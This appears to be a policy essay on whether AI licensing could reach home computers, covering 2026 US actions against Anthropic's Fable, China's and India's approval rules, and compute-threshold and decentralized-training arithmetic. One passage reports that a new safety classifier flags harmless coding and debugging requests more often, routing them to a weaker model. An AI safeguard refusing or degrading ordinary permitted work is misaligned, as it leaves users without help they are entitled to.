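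The exclusion of open models matters most to people who run AI at home, and it may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meeting told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. An extension would still be officially voluntary. Open-weight developers disagreed about whether being left out helped them. It spares them a review that larger competitors may feel obliged to undergo, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models with an unofficial government seal of approval.

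Secrecy also makes the gradual version of the claim about home computers hard to test. Nobody outside a small circle can tell which models a classified threshold covers, or whether officials have lowered it, whereas anyone can compare a model with a published threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In September, one person familiar with the process summed up the definition for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." That may work for three or four laboratories in regular contact with officials, but a small company has no such contact. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

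Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the end of September, after a meeting with Trump. It relies on independent audits and the companies' internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

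### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created "de facto licensing" because in practice it sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. The Center thinks "voluntary" means little when a refusal could bring an export order. Adam Thierer, who has opposed AI licensing from the right since 2023, used nearly the same phrase about the August framework. He complained that the administration was working out arbitrary and burdensome rules behind closed doors.

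The events of June give the Center's argument some support. Before the order, officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and Dario Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The license requirement followed. The Center infers that OpenAI, whose turn came two weeks later, cooperated because of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the fastest way to a broad launch. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a company that expects to reach the market sooner with the government's agreement is acting much like a license applicant.

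The administration says companies take part by choice. The June order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) noted. It defended the action against Anthropic on national security grounds, arguing that hostile users might get past Fable's safeguards. Lutnick's remarks fit this account less well. When an interviewer asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and explained, "They've done what we asked," as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

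Some of these events were closer to licensing than others. The June 12 letter imposed a real license requirement, backed by criminal penalties, but it came three days after the release and so began as a recall. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 was licensing only if OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, which seems likely, though nobody has shown it. The August framework includes no known power to block a release. Whether it amounts to licensing in practice depends largely on whether the administration would use export controls against another company that declined to take part. It has done this only once, to a company it was already fighting in court over military contracts.

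Many of the critics do not object to government approval itself. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it lost its models, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. A public licensing law could therefore give companies more protection than they had in June, since they could at least read the standard and appeal.

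### What users lost and kept

People who used Fable had it for three days, then lost it for about 18 days. Anthropic referred to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people," so this was a large interruption, and businesses that had built products on Fable got no warning. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors kept working. People waiting for GPT-5.6 had never had it, and they could use OpenAI's earlier models in the meantime.

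The controls on Fable ended, but a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, remains in place. Anthropic trained it to get the model back online. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer with no interest in hacking may now and then get a weaker answer because of an agreement between the company and the government.

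Nothing changed on anyone's own computer, because the letter named two models that ran on servers under Anthropic's control, and the company could comply by switching them off. A person who had downloaded an open-weight model could run it on June 13 just as they could on June 11. One such model was Kimi K2.7, which, if Anthropic's tests are right, could find the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government when Fable found them.

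The episode therefore does not support the literal claim. It does show that people who depend on a hosted model can lose it within hours because of a letter they never see, which is a practical reason to want models that run at home. Critics of licensing could fairly add that a government might use the same method earlier. A letter sent before release could perhaps keep an American company from publishing a model's weights, since foreigners would also download them. The legal argument would be harder to make once the weights were out, because export rules generally exempt technology that is already public.

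### China's filing system

China has the most developed approval process of the three countries. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment and a filing from anyone who offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Officials read this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

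A company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits its security assessment, information about the model and its training data, its list of blocked keywords, and its test questions. The provincial office can test the model itself before passing the application to the national regulator, which publishes lists of the services that have passed. A technical document from February 2024 called for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions, and required the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Much of the testing concerns political content, because the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values."

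In practice, a company can't lawfully open such a service to the public until officials accept its filing, and they can send the filing back for changes. The process is therefore a license in substance, like pesticide "registration" in the United States, although the word "filing" suggests registration only. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted 302 services.

Small developers are not exempt. The measures set no compute threshold or minimum revenue, and they count individuals as well as organizations as providers. A startup with its own modest chatbot faces the same kind of assessment as Alibaba. A developer who only connects an app to an already approved model can usually register with the provincial office instead, which is quicker, and 105 services did so in 2024. Even so, the Chinese system covers much smaller developers than the frontier licensing proposals in the United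 States, most of which would not cover such a startup.

China's generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Someone who runs Alibaba's Qwen on a home computer isn't providing a service and has nothing to file, but they could become a provider by putting the same model on a public website. The rules affect ordinary users mainly by limiting which hosted services they can use, since officials can have noncompliant foreign services blocked. Strict approval of public services has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of many of their best models for people to download.

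### India's two weeks of asking permission

India's attempt was far broader as written but hardly operated. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms and other intermediaries. Anyone making an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model available to users on the Indian internet was to get the government's explicit permission first and label the model's output as possibly wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done. The advisory followed a controversy over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

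The ministry didn't define either term, and every language model is unreliable to some degree. It also set no minimum size, so a two-person startup with a chatbot would have needed permission just as Google would. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India." The information technology rules that the ministry cited contain no procedure for licensing AI models, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the advisory.

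On March 4 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, wrote on social media that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and would not apply to startups. The advisory itself did not include that exemption. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one that dropped the requirement for everyone, though platforms were still supposed to label unreliable models.

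## How far is a home computer from the thresholds?

Most American proposals apply only above a set amount of training computation, unlike China's measures and India's short-lived advisory. A fast gaming computer would need about 40,000 years to reach the most common threshold, 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning a downloaded model uses far less computation than that, and running one normally doesn't count toward the total. People can get closer to the threshold by pooling their machines, and a few groups have begun pooling theirs.

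### Counting operations

The computation a training run takes depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. Size means the number of weights, which researchers also call parameters. The standard estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. In training, it then works backward through the network to find out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains, so it adds four operations per weight. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass:

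running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure for the run.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts," in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula should count only those. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, started training a model of this kind in August 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports the project's own figure as about 2.7 × 10^24, for slightly more data.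 Both figures are well under the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, but mistakenly counting all 535 billion parameters would give 5.8 × 10^25, which is over it.

### One gaming card

Nvidia's fastest gaming card is the RTX 5090. A leak reported in KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 60 series Rubin expected to release in 2H 2027* suggests that its successor is still some way off. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists the 5090's speed as 209.5 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, the kind commonly used in training. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists "3352 AI TOPS", which is 16 times higher, but that figure is for much less precise 4-bit arithmetic and assumes the card can skip half of the weights because they are zero.

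Chips rarely reach their rated speed in training because they spend much of the time waiting for data, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. A card rated at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s would then run at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one card running day and night would perform roughly 2.5 × 10^21 operations a year.

The lowest general threshold compared here comes from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require government approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. Biden's 2023 executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

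| Training compute | A rule or proposal with a threshold there | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | S. 2938 and California's SB 53 | About 40,000 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | Sanders-Casar bill, pause and charters | About 4,000 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, registration and testing | About 400 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | Biden's order, reporting on biological models (revoked) | About 40 years |
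| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, approval and monitoring | About 4 years |

More favorable assumptions wouldn't bring 10^26 operations within reach. A card running at its full rated speed would still need about 15,000 years, and one that could train at 40 percent of Nvidia's advertised 4-bit speed would need about 2,400. Eight cards in one house would draw 4.6 kilowatts and take 5,000 years.

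The bottom two rows are exceptions to the general rule that these thresholds are far beyond anything a person could do at home. Someone with ten of these cards could pass 10^22 FLOP in about five months, which is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens. Such a model would be weak by current standards, but its maker would need official approval under the draft treaty. No government backs the treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

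The gap is mainly due to the number of chips, not the quality of each one. By the same 16-bit measure, an H100 is only about five times as fast as an RTX 5090. The measure in the export rules rates gaming cards more favorably because it uses each chip's best result at any precision. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank IAPS, describes some gaming cards as potential substitutes for data center chips. Even a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26. The Marin run would take about a thousand years on one RTX 5090, but the project planned to finish it in about three months using 792 chips in 11 racks of Nvidia's data center systems.

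### Fine-tuning and running a model at home

Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred novels. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or just under 17 hours on the card. About 20 million such jobs would add up to 10^26 FLOP.

Memory is a tighter limit than speed. Ordinary training has to store the weights, a correction for each weight, and a record of earlier corrections. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that can take more than 100 gigabytes, and the RTX 5090 has 32. Hobbyists usually avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, which also takes somewhat less arithmetic than the formula suggests.

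Running the model takes much less computation than fine-tuning it. Generating a million tokens takes 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^6, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, one three-hundredth of the fine-tuning job. The card could do the arithmetic in 200 seconds, but the job would take about two and a half hours for a single user because the card has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory for each new token.

Training thresholds exclude the computation used to run a model because they measure the computation used to train it, as a rough guide to what it can do. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the training total is the same whether one person uses it or a hundred million do. Even if a law counted running a model, a graphics card generating text nonstop for one person would need nearly two million years to reach 10^26 operations.

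The distinction between running and training a model is less clear in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. For INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect model, a network of outside machines generated the answers, using four times as much computation as the machines that adjusted the weights, according to Epoch AI. The owners of the outside machines were only running the model, but as part of its training. A law that counts all the computation used in training would presumably include their share in the developer's total.

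Some fine-tuning rules protect hobbyists much better than others. Reaching SB 1047's minimum for fine-tuning would take about 12,000 years on one card. SB 53 counts only the fine-tuner's own computation, so reaching its threshold would take the full 40,000 years. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take nearly a century on the same card.

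S. 2938 and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft could both be read as counting a model's original training too. The hobbyist's own computation would then hardly matter, because the largest Llama 3.1 is already over the 10^25 threshold, and fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would add less than a thousandth of one percent. Rules on releasing or possessing a model raise the same problem, because they apply the threshold to the model regardless of how much computation its owner did. The 40,000-year figure is therefore reassuring only if a law counts the user's computation alone.

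### When do many cards count as a cluster?

Biden's 2023 order also required companies and individuals to report large computing clusters, which it defined by speed rather than the total operations in a training run. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 later used the same speed threshold for its customer checks.

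An RTX 5090 performs 209.5 trillion operations per second, so it would take about 480,000 of them to reach 10^20, and the cards alone would draw about 275 megawatts. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations and didn't specify a precision, so someone who used Nvidia's advertised figure would need only about 30,000 cards, which is still a large data center. Half a million gaming computers in separate homes wouldn't have counted, whatever their combined speed, because they weren't in one place.

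### Could many home computers train a model together?

Thierer's argument that licensing would require surveillance of everyone depends partly on whether scattered machines can replace a data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that split a training run across several of their own sites and communities that train models over the internet without central control. A regulator could find the companies fairly easily because each site is large. Home computers would matter only in community training, which faces two technical problems.

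Memory is one obstacle to training a large model at home. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they fill about 1.3 terabytes, so holding them would take more than 40 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Training the model would take several times as many.

The other is communication. In an ordinary training run, the chips share each small change to the weights with one another, often several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Links inside data centers carry hundreds of gigabits per second, but Epoch AI puts a typical home connection's upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. It calculates that sharing one full update of DeepSeek V3 at that speed would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 updates needed for training would take around 5,000 years. If each exchange could take no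 more than ten minutes, the largest model that could be trained this way would have about 600 million parameters.

Researchers have found several ways around this. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains a copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps before sharing anything. This cuts communication by a factor of up to 500, with only a small loss of quality in the original tests. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a data center to get the same result. Participants can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes. The model can also be split, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. This suits gaming cards because no single card has to hold the whole model. It also works better as models grow, since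 the amount of arithmetic increases faster than the data sent between machines.

In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported in *Covenant-72B* what they called the largest decentralized pre-training run so far. Participants could join without being on an approved list, and they compressed their updates more than 146-fold. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's largest Llama 2 model from 2023. But each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are data center chips, so few if any would have been using a home computer.

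The Pluralis-8B run matters more for home users. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agora* in July that 330 contributors had trained this model over 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The pool still got 63 percent as much training out of its computing power as a centralized set of H100s would have.

| Run | Hardware | Training compute, by the formula | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
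|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | About 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Groups of at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B | Mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | About 1/3,900 |

The gap to actual frontier models is probably wider than the gap to the thresholds. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the computation used for models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Astral Codex Ten gave the same proportion in July 2026. This comparison is less certain than one with a fixed threshold because companies seldom publish how much computation they use for training.

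Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second, equivalent to 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, the pool would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^23 in a little over four months, but 10^26 would take about 360 years. Volunteers with gaming cards can already exceed the approval threshold in the draft treaty, but not the thresholds in any of the American bills.

The participants weren't quite ordinary home users either. Avraham and colleagues set a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second after slower connections caused more failures in testing. That is more than three times the typical home upload speed, so many people with a suitable card would not have qualified.

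### How many home computers would a frontier run take?

A pool would need about 145,000 RTX 5090s running at 40 percent of their rated speed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. It would need about 430,000 contributors with the mixture of hardware that trained Pluralis-8B, even if adding people caused no further losses.

Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a training network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is over the Sanders-Casar threshold but a fifth of 10^26. This comparison overstates what volunteers could achieve in AI training, because Folding@home could hand out largely independent pieces of work, whereas computers training one model have to keep exchanging updates.

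Plan A, the proposal for an international AI deal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, gives a much larger estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. The blog concludes that no one, not even the Chinese government, could do this in secret.

The estimate is so much higher partly because most phones and laptops are far slower than a top gaming card. It is therefore a poor guide to what owners of gaming cards could do, since a few hundred thousand of them are a tiny fraction of the world's computer users. An organizer would still find it hard to keep the project secret, because they would have to recruit these owners publicly. For comparison, Pluralis-8B attracted 330 participants. An organizer with money could more easily rent data center chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use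 most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

The computing power used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical obstacles can be overcome but doubts that the projects will gather enough hardware this decade. That seems right for volunteers, who would have to buy the cards and pay for the electricity themselves.

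Paying people to use their computers could change this. A Microsoft patent proposes training AI on idle gaming PCs, possibly in return for rewards, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026). Microsoft may never build such a system, but it could reach far more gamers than a startup can.

Pooling may also help people fine-tune models too large for their own cards. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a system that does this over the internet and processes data more than 40 times as fast as the same setup without compression. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of 10^25.

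If a pooled run did cross a threshold, someone would have to hold the license, and the organizer is the obvious candidate. The American bills were mostly written with a single developer in mind, and it isn't clear how they would apply to a person who lent a graphics card to a project for a weekend. Anyone could apply to join the Pluralis-8B run, but Pluralis's servers controlled which machines could join, checked that their software was unaltered and assigned each one a part of the model. No contributor held all the weights. A regulator could have dealt with Pluralis and ignored the contributors. If a network had no organizer at all, the government would have to pursue the participants or give up on enforcing the rule. For the foreseeable future, that problem is confined to models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

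## Would the thresholds have to fall until they reached home computers?

A 10^26 threshold is far beyond a home computer only while the number stays where it is. People who make the gradual version of the claim expect it to fall, and their argument has three steps:

1. Training methods improve, so each year a developer needs less computation to reach a given capability.
2. A capability dangerous enough to license today will be just as dangerous when it is cheap.
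3. Officials who want to keep that capability under license must therefore keep lowering the threshold, until it reaches what a home computer can do.

Some supporters of strict rules reason in the same way. Yudkowsky wanted a training cap that would fall over the years, and S. 2938 calls for a plan that stays effective as algorithms become more efficient. The evidence that training gets cheaper is strong, but whether a capability stays dangerous depends on the capability. Governments also have several ways to avoid lowering the thresholds to the level of home computers, though each would leave some dangerous models uncovered.

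### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the usual name for improvements in methods and data that let a developer get the same result with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relationship:

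capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. Meta trained the models in each of its Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with the same methods but different amounts of computation, so comparing models within a family gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

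This figure is rough because k rests on only 12 models from one company. Results for the first two Llama families imply that the requirement falls about fivefold and fourfold a year. Those for Llama 3.1 imply a twentyfold fall, but Ho and colleagues trust that estimate less. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the requirement halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold fall each year.

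Sixfold could also be too low for 2026. The evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But the models' measured capabilities have not started improving correspondingly faster, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

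For a threshold on training compute, the relevant estimate is the sixfold one. It is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which refers to the price in dollars of getting answers from a finished model. That price can fall because chips get cheaper, because companies serve models more efficiently or because they accept lower profits, and none of these changes the number of operations needed to train the model. Price estimates also vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year and another of only about threefold for a mathematics competition.

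### Six years to one gaming card

One RTX 5090 can perform about 2.5 × 10^21 training operations in a year, or 1/40,000 of 10^26. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold a year, the gap closes in ln(40,000) ÷ ln(6) = 5.9 years. It would take 9.6 years if the requirement fell threefold a year and 3.5 if it fell twentyfold. On the central estimate of sixfold, someone with one such card could spend 2033 training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today.

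The card would still perform 2.5 × 10^21 operations a year, so a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would still not cover it. Only faster hardware brings a home computer closer to a fixed threshold. If gaming cards became a third faster every year, one could perform 10^26 operations in a year after about 37 years. The claim that licensing would gradually reach home computers therefore depends on someone lowering the threshold.

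The table shows what would happen if officials divided the threshold by six each year, starting from 10^26. The costs are based on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its rated speed.

| Threshold | Years until it falls this far | Cost of renting chips for a run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 | $14 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.6 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.9 | $140,000 |
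| 10^22 FLOP | 5.1 | $14,000 |
| 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP (one card for a year) | 5.9 | $3,500 |

A falling threshold would reach home computers last. The rule would cover startups within two years, then university laboratories, then people who rent chips with their savings. All of them would have reason to object before it reached gaming PCs, and some people are already objecting on their behalf. In October 2026, David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

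Sacks, by then a former adviser to Trump, criticized the line again on November 30. He said it was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models and would burden small firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The concern about small firms is reasonable, given that a run at the line costs $14 million. Very few independent developers could afford to cross it, though some might fine-tune a model that had already crossed it.

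### What the calculation leaves out

The six-year estimate leaves out some factors that would shorten it. If gaming cards also got a third faster each year, the gap would close in 5.1 years. Someone with ten cards could close it in 4.6 years even without faster hardware. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up algorithmic progress.

Other omissions make the estimate too short. A year on one card is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 300 times as much text. The calculation therefore implies that by 2033 a model of that size could match today's 10^26-FLOP models using a tiny fraction of Llama's training text. Nobody knows whether this is possible. A small model has limited room for facts, and no training method can teach it facts missing from its data. Ordinary training of a model that size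 also needs several times the memory of an RTX 5090.

The sixfold rate may not hold for small runs either. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale because they lack the data to test it, though they say progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. One card-year is near the bottom of that range. The figures also cover only the final training run, not the failed runs and experiments that taught the developer how to do it. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a hobbyist in 2033 might be working with the published methods of 2031.

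A hobbyist could take a shortcut called distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because part of the computation behind them went into the larger model. Distillation could bring the crossing forward by years, but only for people with access to a model that was already as capable.

People who have that access may not need to train anything. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. Companies had trained those models in data centers and published the weights. If both patterns continue, people will be able to download a given capability to a home computer about five years before anyone can train it there. By the time officials lowered a training threshold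 to the level of one gaming card, owners of such cards would have been running equally capable models for years, so the change would achieve very little.

But a government that had stopped companies from publishing those weights would have a much stronger reason to control home training, which would then be one of the few remaining ways for a person to get such a model without permission. The gradual claim is therefore most plausible where the indirect claim has already come true.

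### Most of the year's Claude models were under 10^26

The frontier may already have moved below the most common threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital reported. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

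The next day, backslashN (2026) quoted the post in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* as saying that many of the models used "considerably less," and noted that McCandlish had confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" means the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. That seems likely, since they are the company's largest. Even so, Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models is too high for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

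The disclosure matters for any law that uses 10^26 as its threshold. S. 2938 would require testing only above that threshold, so most of the year's new Claude models would not have needed its tests. California's SB 53 would cover somewhat more, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer and has to keep its safety plan. But the company doesn't have to produce the state's release report for a model below the threshold, however capable the model is.

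Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to be especially dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that threshold in 2024 as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4 and Claude 3. Companies have since built much better models without always using that much computation.

Legislators who want to cover those models now have a good reason to lower the threshold, and some had started before Kaplan's post. SB 1047, SB 53 and S. 2938 all used 10^26, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill and the Anthropic draft use 10^25. People who claim that thresholds would fall gradually could fairly call this the start. But the European Union's AI Act has used 10^25 since 2024, and the Center for AI Policy moved in the opposite direction when it replaced its 10^24 threshold with a $1 billion spending test. The threshold would also need almost four more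 tenfold cuts to get from 10^25 to one card-year.

A threshold can also cover more models without falling if legislators change what counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Their hardest case is a model that keeps learning while people use it. If the law counted all the computation used to run such a model, a popular one could exceed almost any threshold, even if people ran it at home.

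Supporters of international agreements have a different reason to worry about Kaplan's figures. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for such plans because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough, or might be already. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A expected. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, which outsiders don't know.

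These commenters' conclusion differs from the gradual claim's. A government that can no longer monitor all the relevant computers can either extend its monitoring to smaller ones or accept that controls on training only gain time, and use that time to prepare. Plan A relies on the second option.

### Does a dangerous capability stay dangerous?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that more efficient training lets more people reach a given capability, and also lets the developers with the most computation go further. The largest developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before it spreads.

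Ho and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed amount of computation, better methods add about 0.3 points of capability a year on their scale, while the frontier gains about 0.55 points, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At those rates, someone who trained a new model every year on the same hardware would get steadily better results but fall about a quarter of a point further behind the frontier each year.

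Whether this lead makes people safer depends on the danger. It helps most with security flaws. A home-trained model in 2033 that could find flaws as well as Mythos does today would mostly be searching software that better models had already checked, and the flaws they found would be gone wherever owners had installed the fixes. Anthropic gave Mythos to security partners first for this reason. Old hospital equipment that nobody updates would still be vulnerable.

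Biological weapons are a harder case. Instructions for making a dangerous virus work just as well when a better model exists elsewhere. Defenses such as vaccines and checks on synthetic DNA orders take years to build, and governments have to pay for them in advance. If a single gaming card could produce a model that gave reliable help with such a weapon, the argument for lowering the thresholds would be strong, even though today's thresholds are far above what home computers can reach.

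Officials don't always extend a restriction to more accessible models with the same capability. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable in June 2026, it took no action against Kimi K2.7, a downloadable model that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. An American agency could do little about copies of a Chinese model already in circulation. This is only one case, but it suggests governments tend to regulate the companies they can reach.

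### Rules that don't have to follow the line down

Governments could raise the threshold as the frontier advances. For example, a law might cover only training runs at least a tenth as large as the biggest of the previous year. No home computer would come close, because the threshold would rise along with spending on data centers. But the law would stop covering a model once larger ones appeared, even if the model could still help someone make a weapon. To avoid this, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that some models behind the frontier should still need a license.

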